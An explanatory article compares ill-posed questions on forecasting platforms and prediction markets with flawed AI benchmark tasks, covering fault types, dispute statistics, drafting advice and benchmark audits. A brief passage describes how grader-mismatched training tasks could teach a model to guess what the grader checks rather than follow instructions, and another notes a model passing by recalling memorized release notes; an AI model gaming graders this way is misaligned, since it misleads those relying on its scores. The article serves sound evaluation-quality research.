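# Who should bear the cost of an ill-posed AI task? Evidence from forecasting platforms and prediction markets

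## What makes a task ill-posed, and who can end up paying for it

An ill-posed task is one that nobody can correctly complete, or fairly judge, as written. AI developers now test and train their models on large sets of written tasks, and users give finished models many more, so faults in the writing have real consequences. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets have had the same problem for years, because both depend on written questions that somebody must later settle. On a forecasting platform, people give probabilities for future events and earn scores for accuracy. On a prediction market, they buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens.

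In 2025, traders on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He then appeared in a single-breasted jacket with patch chest pockets and matching trousers. News outlets hedged on whether to call it a suit, and traders contested the outcome, according to *SoK*, a survey of prediction market designs (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025).

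A coding task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests models on repairing real open-source software, went wrong for a similar reason. A user of the Python tool pylint had complained that its diagram generator ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The model receives that complaint and the existing code, but not the tests that will grade its repair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), those tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the complaint doesn't mention. A model can fix the problem completely and still fail with an import error because it gave its function another name.

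Each author left out a fact needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as what counts as a suit or what name the function must have. Such tasks are *underspecified*, and someone who does the work well can still lose by guessing wrong about the missing fact.

An ill-posed task is different from a hard one. A coin flip is very hard to call, but Metaculus, a forecasting platform, points out that people can still forecast its odds, and everyone will agree afterwards on which side landed up. By contrast, everyone who was there has an opinion on whether the weather was nice on a given day, but no amount of evidence can settle it, an example taken from UMA's *Polymarket*, a guide for the people who vote on disputed markets. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* offer a test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant say definitively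 whether the stated criteria came true? A hard question can pass this test, but a question on whether two countries will be "at war" may fail it, because the clairvoyant would see all the fighting and still not know what the question's writer meant by war. The equivalent for a coding task would be a programmer of unlimited skill who has only the text and the code. That programmer still could not work out the name `get_annotation`.

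Results alone don't reliably show which tasks are ill-posed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found material faults in well over half of them. Presumably many of the others were just hard. A pass is also weak evidence that a task is well-posed, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the text did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the software's later release notes, which the task did not supply.

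Not every gap in a task's instructions makes it ill-posed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a second benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the surrounding code so that they could tell true underspecification from ambiguity that a careful reader can clear up by studying nearby files and conventions. Whether a task is ill-posed therefore depends partly on what the answerer can consult.

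### Four kinds of fault

**Ambiguous wording** leaves more than one reasonable reading, as in the suit market. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* warns people who put questions to AI forecasting agents about the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" A press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger could each count as expansion for the robotaxi company, and they would come months apart. A single word can also create the ambiguity. Rahman and colleagues list a market on whether Zelenskyy would be "the" TIME Person of the Year for 2022, which traders contested after the magazine named both him and the spirit of Ukraine.

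**Contradictory requirements** cannot all be met at once. On a platform, two parts of the same page can disagree. Platforms resolve some of these conflicts in advance by ranking the parts. Metaculus ranks a question's resolution criteria, which state how staff will settle the question and from what source, above the background text. Polymarket tells traders that a market resolves by its rules, whatever the title suggests. If a user asks an AI agent to cover all forty clauses of a contract in a fifty-word summary and doesn't say which requirement matters more, the agent must choose which one to drop.

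**An infeasible demand** is clear, but nobody can meet it with the tools, information or permissions given. Polymarket traders bet on whether a US strike had destroyed the Iranian nuclear facility at Fordow. The two countries gave different accounts, and no neutral party got access to the site. Traders could still estimate the odds, but whoever had to settle the market lacked the means to determine the outcome. With AI agents, the obstacle more often affects the one answering, such as when a user wants figures from a database that the agent has no permission to open.

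The last kind of fault is **a source or grader that does not match the text**. (A grader is the test, program or judge that decides whether an AI system's output passes.) The pylint task also has this fault, since its tests required one particular name. In another SWE-bench Verified task, the text describes one bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but the tests check for three fixes because they came from a code change that made all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug and fail on the other two. A mismatch can also favour the answerer. Some SWE-Bench Pro tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes pass. Forecasting questions can have a milder mismatch with their data sources. A question about US COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC", the federal health agency, could refer to the actual number of deaths or to the agency's published figure, and Metaculus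 admits that question writers often don't make clear which they mean.

These faults overlap in practice. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro sometimes assigned a task a different fault than OpenAI's automated pipeline did, and they were more likely to give one task several labels. Distinguishing the faults is still useful because a better definition would fix the suit market but not the Fordow market.

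### The people involved and what they stand to lose

The *author* writes the task. The *answerer* is the forecaster, trader or AI system that responds to it. The *adjudicator* is the person, group or program that decides the outcome or decides that there is none. When the task is ill-posed, at least one of them bears a cost, and people who only read the results may bear one too.

The most visible harm from an ill-posed question is a lost stake or a bad score. A winning Polymarket share pays one dollar and a losing share nothing, so a ruling on what counts as a suit moves money from traders who read the question one way to those who read it another. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and accepts that when two diligent forecasters reach different but reasonable readings, one of them will probably score badly through no fault of their own.

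Ill-posed tasks also waste work. Metaculus can annul a question, ruling that it has no valid outcome. This spares forecasters who read the question differently from its author, but it discards the research of everyone who read it as the author meant. Checking and repairing tasks takes labour too. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and its later audit put at least six engineers on each of the 138 suspect ones.

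Delay matters most when money is tied up. Polymarket settles an undisputed market about two hours after someone proposes an outcome. A dispute can extend that to four to six days, during which holders of winning shares cannot redeem them.

The remaining harm is a forecaster's track record or a model's benchmark score that misstates what they can do. Overly strict tests lower benchmark scores, while memorized solutions and tests that check too little raise them. OpenAI uses such results in deployment and safety decisions, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release. This harm is also the least likely to draw complaints. Traders who lose money on an unclear market have a strong incentive to dispute the result, as UMA observes in *What is a Prediction Market Dispute?* (2024). Nobody has a comparable reason to challenge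 a benchmark score that is too high.

### From opening to settlement on three platforms

Any logged-in user can propose a question on **Metaculus**. Volunteer moderators review the draft, ask for changes and decide whether to publish it. Once the question opens, forecasters enter probabilities and can revise or withdraw them until it closes. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve the question, and its author cannot reserve that power. Besides resolving a yes-or-no question as Yes or No, administrators can resolve it as Ambiguous when reality is unclear, for example because news reports conflict, or annul it when reality is clear but the question does not provide for what happened. Neither Ambiguous nor annulled questions count towards anyone's score.

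**Kalshi**, a US exchange, also decides the outcomes of its own markets. Each contract names a source and sets out rules, which the exchange applies after the contract expires. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* says this takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the source's data arrive. Some contracts specify what happens if the ordinary rule gives no answer. In one sports contract, the exchange chooses a "last fair price" if the organisers cancel a whole season before anyone can determine the result. A committee of Kalshi's board can make binding rulings on disputed or ambiguous outcomes, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

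In most Polymarket markets, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, usually about $750, which they lose if the proposal turns out to be wrong or premature. A two-hour challenge period follows. If nobody objects, the market resolves as proposed and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A challenger must post a bond of the same size, which opens a second round of proposal and challenge. If the second proposal is also challenged, the outcome is decided by a vote among holders of the token issued by UMA, the blockchain protocol that Polymarket uses to settle outcomes.

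Voters can give four answers. Two are yes and no, or the names of two competitors. The third, "unknown/50-50", is for a question that nobody can determine. It has a value of 0.5, halfway between no and yes, so each side's share pays fifty cents. The fourth, "too early", rejects the request and leaves the market running. In UMA's weather example, a voter who receives the question the day before the relevant date should answer "too early", and one who receives it the day after should answer "unknown/50-50". A plain pass-or-fail grader cannot distinguish a question that waiting will resolve from one that it won't.

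People who propose or challenge an outcome on Polymarket must post a bond, which they can lose if they are wrong. The bond doesn't penalize whoever wrote a bad question, although some other designs, such as the early blockchain market Augur, have also required question writers to put up money.

### The same roles around an AI system

The three roles carry over to AI, though the same party may hold two of them.

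| Setting | Author | Answerer | Adjudicator | Where the cost tends to land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform question | A user or the platform | Forecaster or trader | Staff, the exchange or token holders | The answerer's score or stake |
| Benchmark item | Benchmark builder | Model under test | Tests or a judge | The model's score and anyone who relies on it |
| Training task with a reward | Developer or contractor | Model in training | Program that computes the reward | The model's later behaviour, and so its users |
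| Request to a deployed agent | User | Agent | Usually the same user, afterwards | The user's time and money, sometimes other people's |

The builder of a benchmark item usually chooses the adjudicator and fixes its verdicts in advance, but may not have written the task's wording. SWE-bench tasks, for example, come from discussions and code changes that software maintainers produced for one another. OpenAI notes that the tests served to validate one particular change. These tests were not meant as a neutral standard for every possible solution.

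An ill-posed task matters more in training, because the reward changes the model. If the grader requires a function name that the task never states, training reinforces whatever produced that name, whether a lucky guess or a remembered solution, and gives no reward for a correct fix under another name. One such task probably does little harm, but a large share of them could teach a model to guess what the grader checks for and ignore the task's instructions.

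A deployed agent's task may have no resolution criteria at all. The user judges the result when they see it, perhaps against a wish they never wrote down. But the agent can ask questions before it starts, which benchmark items seldom allow.

The comparison is weakest on choice, because traders pick their questions. Someone who finds a market's rules vague can stay out, or buy only at a price low enough to cover the risk of a strange ruling. A Metaculus forecaster who notices a flaw halfway through can withdraw and keep the score earned up to then. It is therefore fair to say that traders, at least those who read the rules, accept some of the risk of bad wording. A model usually cannot decline a task, because whoever runs the benchmark gives it every item and ordinarily counts a blank answer as a failure. The model also has no money to lose, so a penalty on the answerer falls on its developer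 or its user.

A trader can also read the resolution criteria before risking anything, whereas a model under test does not see the tests. Forecasting questions are about the future, so an event that their authors could not have foreseen may break a question that looked sound when it opened. Most people who write AI tasks don't have that excuse. The name was missing from the pylint task on the first day, and the task's author could have found the omission by comparing the text with the tests.

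## Writing a task that can be settled

Forecasting platforms advise question writers on how to catch omissions like the missing function name before anyone has to answer. Most of this advice also applies to people who write tasks for AI systems, since they too have to say in advance what will count as a correct answer.

### The drafting steps

The writer should define every term that could affect the outcome. Metaculus tells its question writers not to worry about being too pedantic in doing this, and recommends adding examples. Ordinary words need defining as much as technical ones. Rethink Priorities describes a bet from 2016 about restaurants selling dishes made mainly of cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June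 2026 traders were disputing whether an interim agreement could count as the "permanent" peace deal that the market required.

A good definition also identifies the evidence. FutureSearch compares a loose question, whether Alphabet will "report Waymo separately", with the version it published, which asks whether Alphabet will break out Waymo's results as a separate reporting segment. With the published version, everyone knows which company filing to check.

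The choice of source used to settle a question can change the question. Kalshi and Polymarket both run markets on New York City's highest temperature. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, point out that Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket one at LaGuardia Airport, and that the two often record different temperatures. If the rules name no source, whoever settles the question has to pick one later. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI systems that bet on Kalshi, excluded a market because public rankings of AI models can disagree on a given day and the rules did not specify which ranking would decide.

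Metaculus also asks for a fallback in case the source stops publishing. Before choosing one, the writer has to know whether the question is about the source or about what it measures. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* illustrates the difference with two questions. Only the World Health Organization can settle when it will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic, but if the question is whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA, another agency's measurements could stand in. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer unless its author stresses otherwise. Tying the outcome too tightly to one source can produce a clear question that measures the wrong thing. For example, one question on a North Korean missile launch resolved No even though the launch took place, because the US Department of Defense never gave the confirmation that the rules required.

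Metaculus asks question writers to imagine plausible edge cases, where the criteria would not cleanly apply, and to say how the question should resolve in each. Some edge cases meet the wording of a question but not its intent. A question about whether an incident in the South China Sea will cause deaths is presumably about conflict between states, but a fatal accident in which a warship ran over a fishing boat would also count. Users who summarize a market's rules for an AI agent often leave out the clauses that cover edge cases. FutureSearch calls this the most common reason for a forecast to disagree with a market "for the wrong reason", and tells users to copy the rules word for word.

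A question can have too many clauses. Metaculus generally rejects a question if settling it would take its staff more than about 15 minutes, unless the question is important. In its checklist, Metaculus also tells writers to remove details that complicate a question without making it more insightful. The title should match the scope of the rules, which is easier when the rules are short.

Dates need a day, a year and a time zone, and amounts need units. Metaculus asks for absolute dates because some of its questions stay open for decades, and a reader ten years from now may not know when "the next 100 years" began. FutureSearch puts the deadline in the question itself so that it isn't lost when someone copies the question into a spreadsheet without the rest of the page. A request for an agent to finish "by the end of the week" is similarly ambiguous if the agent and the user are in different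 time zones.

The clairvoyance test comes last, as a check on all of this. It is older than the platforms. Howard (1988) called it the clarity test in *Decision Analysis*. In his later teaching, the clairvoyant knew every event and measurable quantity perfectly but had no judgment, so a question had to leave nothing to interpret.

When a question fails the test, Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower ones. Nobody can settle whether the US will decline as a world power, but a clairvoyant could say whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050, or whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency. "Improve this report" can be split in the same way, for example into requests to cut it to 2,000 words and to correct its figures against an attached spreadsheet.

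FutureSearch advises reading an AI agent's reasoning after it has worked on a question, which is an easy way for the question's author to spot loose criteria. If the agent spent its effort on what the question means instead of on what will happen, the criteria were too loose.

### Does the wording predict disputes?

The largest body of evidence comes from *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026). They collected 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets from January 2023 to May 2026 and measured features of each that were normally fixed when it opened, such as its topic, wording and named source. The records show whether anyone formally challenged the outcome for 529,408 of these markets. Traders challenged 1,634, or about one in 320.

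Mahrous and Di Pietro matched each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source, because an unmatched comparison would mostly show which subjects attract disputes. They report the results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For events this rare, the odds are almost the same as the chance.

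Their most consistent finding concerns reading difficulty, which they measured with a standard formula that converts word and sentence length into a US school grade. Each additional grade was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, with a plausible range of 14% to 34%. For a market with an average dispute risk of 0.31%, one additional grade would correspond to a risk of about 0.38%.

Because the matched markets shared a source type, this comparison could not measure the effect of the source. Mahrous and Di Pietro used a separate model for that, adjusting for topic and quarter. Markets with no identifiable source had 4.93 times the odds of markets settled by a mechanical feed, such as an automatic price record. (The first group includes some markets whose source the researchers' software failed to recognize.) The unadjusted rates differ even more:

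| What settles the market | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports source | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

The last rate is based on only 18 disputes. Markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain keyword also had a high rate, at 1.64%. Metaculus discourages questions that depend on someone's exact words, because public figures under pressure tend to speak vaguely.

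Markets with at least one edge-case clause, such as a rule for a postponement or a tie, had odds of a dispute 3.8 times as high as markets without one. Among the markets that had such a clause, those that covered more cases had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro think that market authors add these clauses when they expect trouble, so the presence of a clause would be a sign of a risky subject.

None of these figures shows what would happen if an author rewrote a given question, because authors choose the subject, the source and the wording together. Two markets on the same topic in the same quarter can still differ in how messy the underlying event is, and the messier one will probably need longer sentences. Markets that relied on paywalled or otherwise restricted sources had fewer disputes than those that relied on free ones, probably because restricted sources tend to publish definite numbers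 and not because a paywall prevents arguments.

A dispute is also an imperfect sign of an ill-posed question, because someone has to care enough to post a bond. Disputed markets made up 0.31% of markets with dispute records but 8.6% of their trading volume. A badly worded market may settle without a challenge if there is little money in it, and a trader facing a large loss may challenge a sound one. An author who shortens the sentences cannot count on 23% fewer disputes for each grade.

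Using only information available at launch, a statistical model gave a disputed market a higher risk score than an undisputed one 78% of the time. The riskiest 5% of markets contained 27.4% of the disputes. In this sample, reviewing that 5% would have meant reading about 26,500 markets to catch about 450 that were later disputed. The score is therefore a reasonable way to choose questions for human review, but a poor way to reject them automatically.

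Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, were more pessimistic about wording. They gave four AI models the rules and timestamps of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which had been disputed, and asked them to identify the disputed half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57.0% of the time and GPT-4o 40.0%, although most of the models tested did well at the separate task of predicting how a dispute would end. Wen and colleagues infer that the clarity of the rules is not decisive and that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports or late official confirmation.

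Both findings can be true, because wording can change the risk of a dispute while later events determine which questions fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of disputed markets have hard-to-read rules, compared with 45% of undisputed ones. The odds of a dispute are then about 1.8 times as high for a market with hard-to-read rules. But in a sample split evenly between disputed and undisputed markets, someone who guesses from readability alone will be right only 57.5% of the time. Outside such a sample, where one market in 320 draws a dispute, nearly every market with hard-to-read rules still settles without one.

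This doesn't account for the whole difference. A model that ranks markets as well as Mahrous and Di Pietro's would probably beat 57% on an evenly split sample. But their model learned from hundreds of thousands of settled markets and used their topic, date and source type, while Wen and colleagues showed their models only twelve examples. The models Wen and colleagues used are also well behind those available now, so 57% is unlikely to be the best anyone can do from the rules alone.

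### A suit and a bitcoin sale

The rules of the market on Zelenskyy's suit did not define "suit", though they were specific about what evidence would count. As reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, they required a photograph or video of him wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. The images had to be both taken and released within that period, and edited or AI-generated ones did not count. The outcome would depend on a "consensus of credible reporting".

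The word "suit" was already ambiguous. When a reporter asked Zelenskyy in February 2025 why he wasn't wearing one, he promised to wear a *kostium* once the war was over. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word also covers uniforms and coordinated outfits. Zelenskyy wore the disputed outfit at a NATO summit on June 24, and several headlines called it a suit. Relying on press reports didn't resolve the ambiguity, because reporters had no agreed definition either.

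The market resolved to No on July 8, 2025, after $242 million of trading. In the final vote, 93.25% of the voting power went to No and 5.44% to Yes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Only 0.02% went to "unknown/50-50". Voters only had to pick an answer and could agree on No without agreeing on what a suit is, so the lopsided vote does not show that the word was clear. Two earlier rounds had also gone against Yes with more than 90% of the vote, and traders had largely priced in the same result for the last one.

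The author could have required matching trousers and a jacket with lapels, or required that three named news organizations all call the outfit a suit. Some traders would still have thought the result absurd, but they would have been able to read the definition before they bet.

The market on Strategy had a much clearer trigger. Traders bet on whether the company, formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any of its more than 800,000 bitcoin by May 31, 2026. It sold 32 between May 26 and May 31, for about $2.5 million, and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on June 1.

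Accrue's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by ___ ?* gives the wording of this series of markets. A market resolves to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the stated date. The main source is information from the company and the blockchain, but credible reporting can also be used. The rules set no deadline for that information to appear. This market needed a clause like the one in the suit market, which required images to be released within the market's period.

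When the filing came out, the price of Yes shares rose from about 10 cents to about 80, according to Galaxy (2026), a financial company that trades in prediction markets. At 1 p.m. that day, Polymarket added a note to the market's page that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and Yes shares fell below one cent within seconds. Traders twice challenged a proposed outcome of No, but the final vote on June 3 upheld No with 98.6% of the voting power (The Block, *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026). One trader who had bought Yes shares on June 1 claimed to have lost $500,000.

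Galaxy regards the note as a retroactive change to the rules. It discloses that it held Yes shares, so it had a stake in the outcome, but the original text supports that reading. The opposing argument is that a market cannot resolve on information that did not exist at its deadline. That rule is reasonable, but nobody had written it down. Metaculus favours the true answer by default over what a source had published at the time, so the question would presumably have resolved to Yes there.

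Every market in the series had the same gap in its wording, but it mattered for only one, because the company happened to sell just before that market's deadline and file just after it. Earlier deadlines had passed without a known sale, and The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) notes that the June 30 and December 31 versions resolved to Yes without a dispute.

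The clairvoyance test would not have caught this, because a clairvoyant knows what day the company sold the bitcoin without needing a filing. An adjudicator has to work from evidence, so the question writer also needs to ask what the adjudicator will be able to see on the day of settlement. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight AI models write forecasting questions that were supposed to resolve within a set 30-day window. A separate AI system then dated each question's resolution to when sufficient evidence appeared, which can be later than the event itself.

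Galaxy proposes that every market should state from the start whether the event or its confirmation must meet the deadline. Either choice would have prevented this dispute. If the event must meet the deadline, the market has to stay open long enough for evidence to arrive, which ties up traders' money. If the confirmation must meet it, the market can settle at once, but traders are betting partly on when the company will file its paperwork.

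### Two rewrites

The following question is invented, but the verb "expand" comes from FutureSearch's example about London. The title is "Will Waymo expand to Lisbon in 2027?" Under the rules, the question resolves to Yes if Waymo announces a Lisbon service by the end of next year, and the source is Waymo's monthly passenger figures for the city.

| Draft | Rewrite | Fault removed |
|---|---|---|
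| "Expand to Lisbon" | A member of the public pays for and completes a Waymo ride within the municipality of Lisbon, with no human driver or safety operator in the car. | Ambiguous wording: a permit or a test drive could also have counted. |
| The title asks about expansion, the rules about an announcement. | The title becomes "Will Waymo complete a paid driverless ride in Lisbon in 2027?", and the rules ask the same thing. | Contradictory requirements |
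| "By the end of next year" | The ride takes place between January 1 and December 31, 2027, Lisbon time. | Ambiguous wording: the year depended on when someone read the question. |
| Waymo's monthly passenger figures for Lisbon | A public statement by Waymo decides. If Waymo makes none, matching reports from Reuters and the Associated Press decide. | A source that does not match the text, since passenger figures don't record announcements. The demand may also have been infeasible, because Waymo might never publish such figures. |
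| Nothing about late disclosure | Evidence published by January 31, 2028 counts. If none has appeared by then, the answer is No. | Ambiguous wording: the rules did not say whether the ride or its disclosure had to meet the deadline. |

A determined reader could still find a gap, such as whether a ride bought with a promotional credit counts as paid. The author could add clauses about credits and refunds, but each one would make the rules harder to read. It seems sensible to add a clause only when the case is likely enough to matter.

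The coding task is invented too. A user tells an agent: "Make the monthly sales export faster. Don't change the output, but remove the duplicates. Check the result against the live database." The agent has no password for the database. The tests, which the agent can't see, call a function named `export_sales` and fail any solution that takes more than ten seconds.

| Draft | Rewrite | Fault removed |
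|---|---|---|
| "Faster", with a ten-second limit that appears only in the tests | "The export must finish within ten seconds on the attached sample file, on the test machine provided." | Ambiguous wording, and a grader that does not match the text |
| "Don't change the output, but remove the duplicates" | "Keep only the first row for each order number. Leave the other rows, their order and the column names as they are." | Contradictory requirements |
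| "Check the result against the live database" | "Compare the result with the attached copy of the data. You don't need access to the database." | An infeasible demand |
| Nothing about rows that have no order number | "Keep any row without an order number, and list those rows in your reply." | Ambiguous wording: such rows might or might not have counted as duplicates. |
| A function name that appears only in the tests | "Name the function `export_sales`. It takes the month in the form 2027-03." | A grader that does not match the text |

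The author could also fix the function name problem by changing the tests to run the export through the program's existing menu command, so that a function with any name can pass. If no other code depends on the name, this repair is better because it keeps the instructions shorter and accepts correct solutions that the original tests would have rejected.

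## Finding the ill-posed tasks in a set

Careful drafting reduces the number of ill-posed tasks, but a set of several hundred will probably still contain some. Before anyone relies on the set, its author needs to estimate how many there are and find as many as possible.

### What the platforms count

The known rates for forecasting platforms and prediction markets differ by a factor of more than twenty:

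| What the rate counts | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions that staff annulled | Not given | Past questions | About 8% |
| Polymarket markets with at least one dispute | 1,634 | 529,408 markets with dispute records | 0.31% |
| Trading volume in those disputed markets | Not given | All trading in 802,863 markets | 5.8% |
| Polymarket markets that settled 50-50, void or in some other unusual way | 3,491 | 802,863 resolved markets | 0.4% |

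The Polymarket figures come from Mahrous and Di Pietro. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the Metaculus rate without a source, so that rate is only a rough guide.

Annulments and disputes measure different things. Metaculus' annulment rate should be close to the share of its questions that turned out to be ill-posed. A dispute on Polymarket shows only that someone challenged a proposed outcome, possibly because it was proposed too early. The markets on Zelenskyy's suit and Strategy's bitcoin both had gaps in their rules and drew disputes, but both resolved No, so neither would count toward an annulment rate.

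The share of markets with unusual settlements, 0.4%, isn't an annulment rate either. Some are probably sports markets whose rules prescribe an even split if the organisers cancel the match. Such a market is well-posed, because its author planned for the cancellation.

Polymarket's questions are also repetitive. Mahrous and Di Pietro replaced the dates, numbers and amounts in each title with placeholders, and 83% of the markets then had the same title as at least one other. About 343,000 markets are on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall within 15 minutes. Repetition lets one well-tested wording serve thousands of markets, but it doesn't guarantee few disputes. The 15-minute crypto markets had a dispute rate of 0.40%, compared with 0.07% for a common type of tennis market.

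Published dispute rates differ even for Polymarket alone. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed markets among 140,582 in October 2025, or 0.40%. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, counted 4,334 disputes against 2,123,464 proposed outcomes up to September 2026, or 0.20%. The difference in what they counted doesn't explain the gap, because a market that traders challenged in both rounds adds two to Jia and colleagues' total, which should make their rate higher. A more likely reason is that the platform changed a great deal between the two dates, since 74% of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample opened in 2026.

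Missing records also matter, because the markets without dispute records in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample are mostly earlier ones. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a much higher rate, about 1.5% of proposals, but that figure covers UMA's settlement system as a whole, not just Polymarket.

### Estimating the share from a sample

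A dispute rate reflects only the faults that someone chose to raise. A more reliable method is to pick tasks at random and have a careful person work each one through to its outcome. Bosse and colleagues did this with forecasting questions that AI agents had written.

Their agents started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and searched the web to propose one to seven rough questions about each. Other agents then added precise resolution criteria, producing 14,073 drafts. Earlier versions without web search had invented sources and written questions about events that could no longer happen, such as a 2025 launch for a space mission that had already moved to 2026.

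Separate agents then checked each draft for overall quality, ambiguity and resolvability. They rated quality and ambiguity as "bad", "meh", "good" or "great", and a draft needed "great" on both. For resolvability, they judged whether an AI agent would later be able to determine the outcome, and a draft passed only if the answer was "very certainly yes". After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine.

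After the deadlines had passed, an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of these questions and annulled 3 because of missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of figures for one question, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures required for the other two.

The raw rate is 3%, but another sample of 100 could easily have contained one bad question or six. Bosse and colleagues allow for this with a standard Bayesian calculation. It begins by treating every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one bad question and one good one to the sample:

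(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%

The calculation also gives a 95% chance that the true rate is between 1.1% and 8.4%. In the full set of 1,499 questions, that would be about 16 to 126 ill-posed questions.

Bosse and colleagues conclude that their questions are better than Metaculus' in this respect. The evidence is only suggestive, since the range just includes Metaculus' 8%. Their questions also had to resolve within about three months, while some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for unforeseen events.

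Finding no bad questions in a sample doesn't prove that the whole set has none. If the forecaster had found no bad questions in 100, the same method would have given an estimate of 1.0% and an upper limit of 3.6%. Checking 400 questions instead of 100 roughly halves the width of the range. At the forecaster's average of 13 minutes per question, checking 400 would take about 87 hours instead of 22.

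The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If 1,000 tasks come from ten templates, checking 100 of them is little better than checking the wording of ten. An author who uses templates should review all of them first and then sample the tasks for errors in the details that vary.

People can judge a question's soundness differently when they read it than when they resolve it. Bosse and colleagues had expert forecasters read 149 of the questions, and the forecasters rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve successfully. Some of the difference from 3% may be chance. But a gap in the wording also often causes no trouble because the situation it leaves unclear never arises, as with most of the markets on Strategy's bitcoin. The higher figure is probably more relevant to a benchmark, because many models will attempt each task and one of them may eventually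 choose the reading that the author overlooked.

None of this shows how much the filtering helped, because Bosse and colleagues did not resolve the 12,574 drafts they discarded. Some of those were presumably sound. To find out whether a filter works, an author should put a sample of the rejected tasks through the same human check.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

Audits of AI benchmarks have found much higher rates. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to examine the instructions, files and grading methods of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent marked a problem as major if it made the task unsolvable, and as minor if someone with enough expertise could get around it. It found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

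Mathematics had the lowest rate of major problems, at 13.2%. Most of its tasks ask for a definite answer that a program can check, so the faults were mainly in the instructions. Benchmarks on AI safety and alignment had the highest rate, at 42.2%. Their tasks often have several acceptable answers and rely on a detailed rubric or another model's judgment, and about half of the faults were in the grading.

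OpenAI's figure for SWE-bench Verified is higher still, at 59.4%, but it covers only the 138 tasks that o3 had often failed, so it amounts to about 82 tasks. If the benchmark's other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16%.

Several groups have audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one audit. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses two AI models to look for tests that would reject a reasonable solution. It also reports the detailed results behind OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough repair.

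| Who checked the tasks | What they counted | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong contributor | Unsolvable tasks | 15% to 24% |
| OpenAI's automated pipeline | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's human reviewers | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two AI models | Tasks with overly strict tests | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks that they repaired or removed | 66% |

Much of this spread comes from different definitions of a fault. Dan and colleagues counted every task that needed a change of its own, including many for which they only narrowed the script that runs the tests. Their 480 tasks break down as follows:

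| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something that the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| The grading setup or environment decides the result, whatever the solution | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
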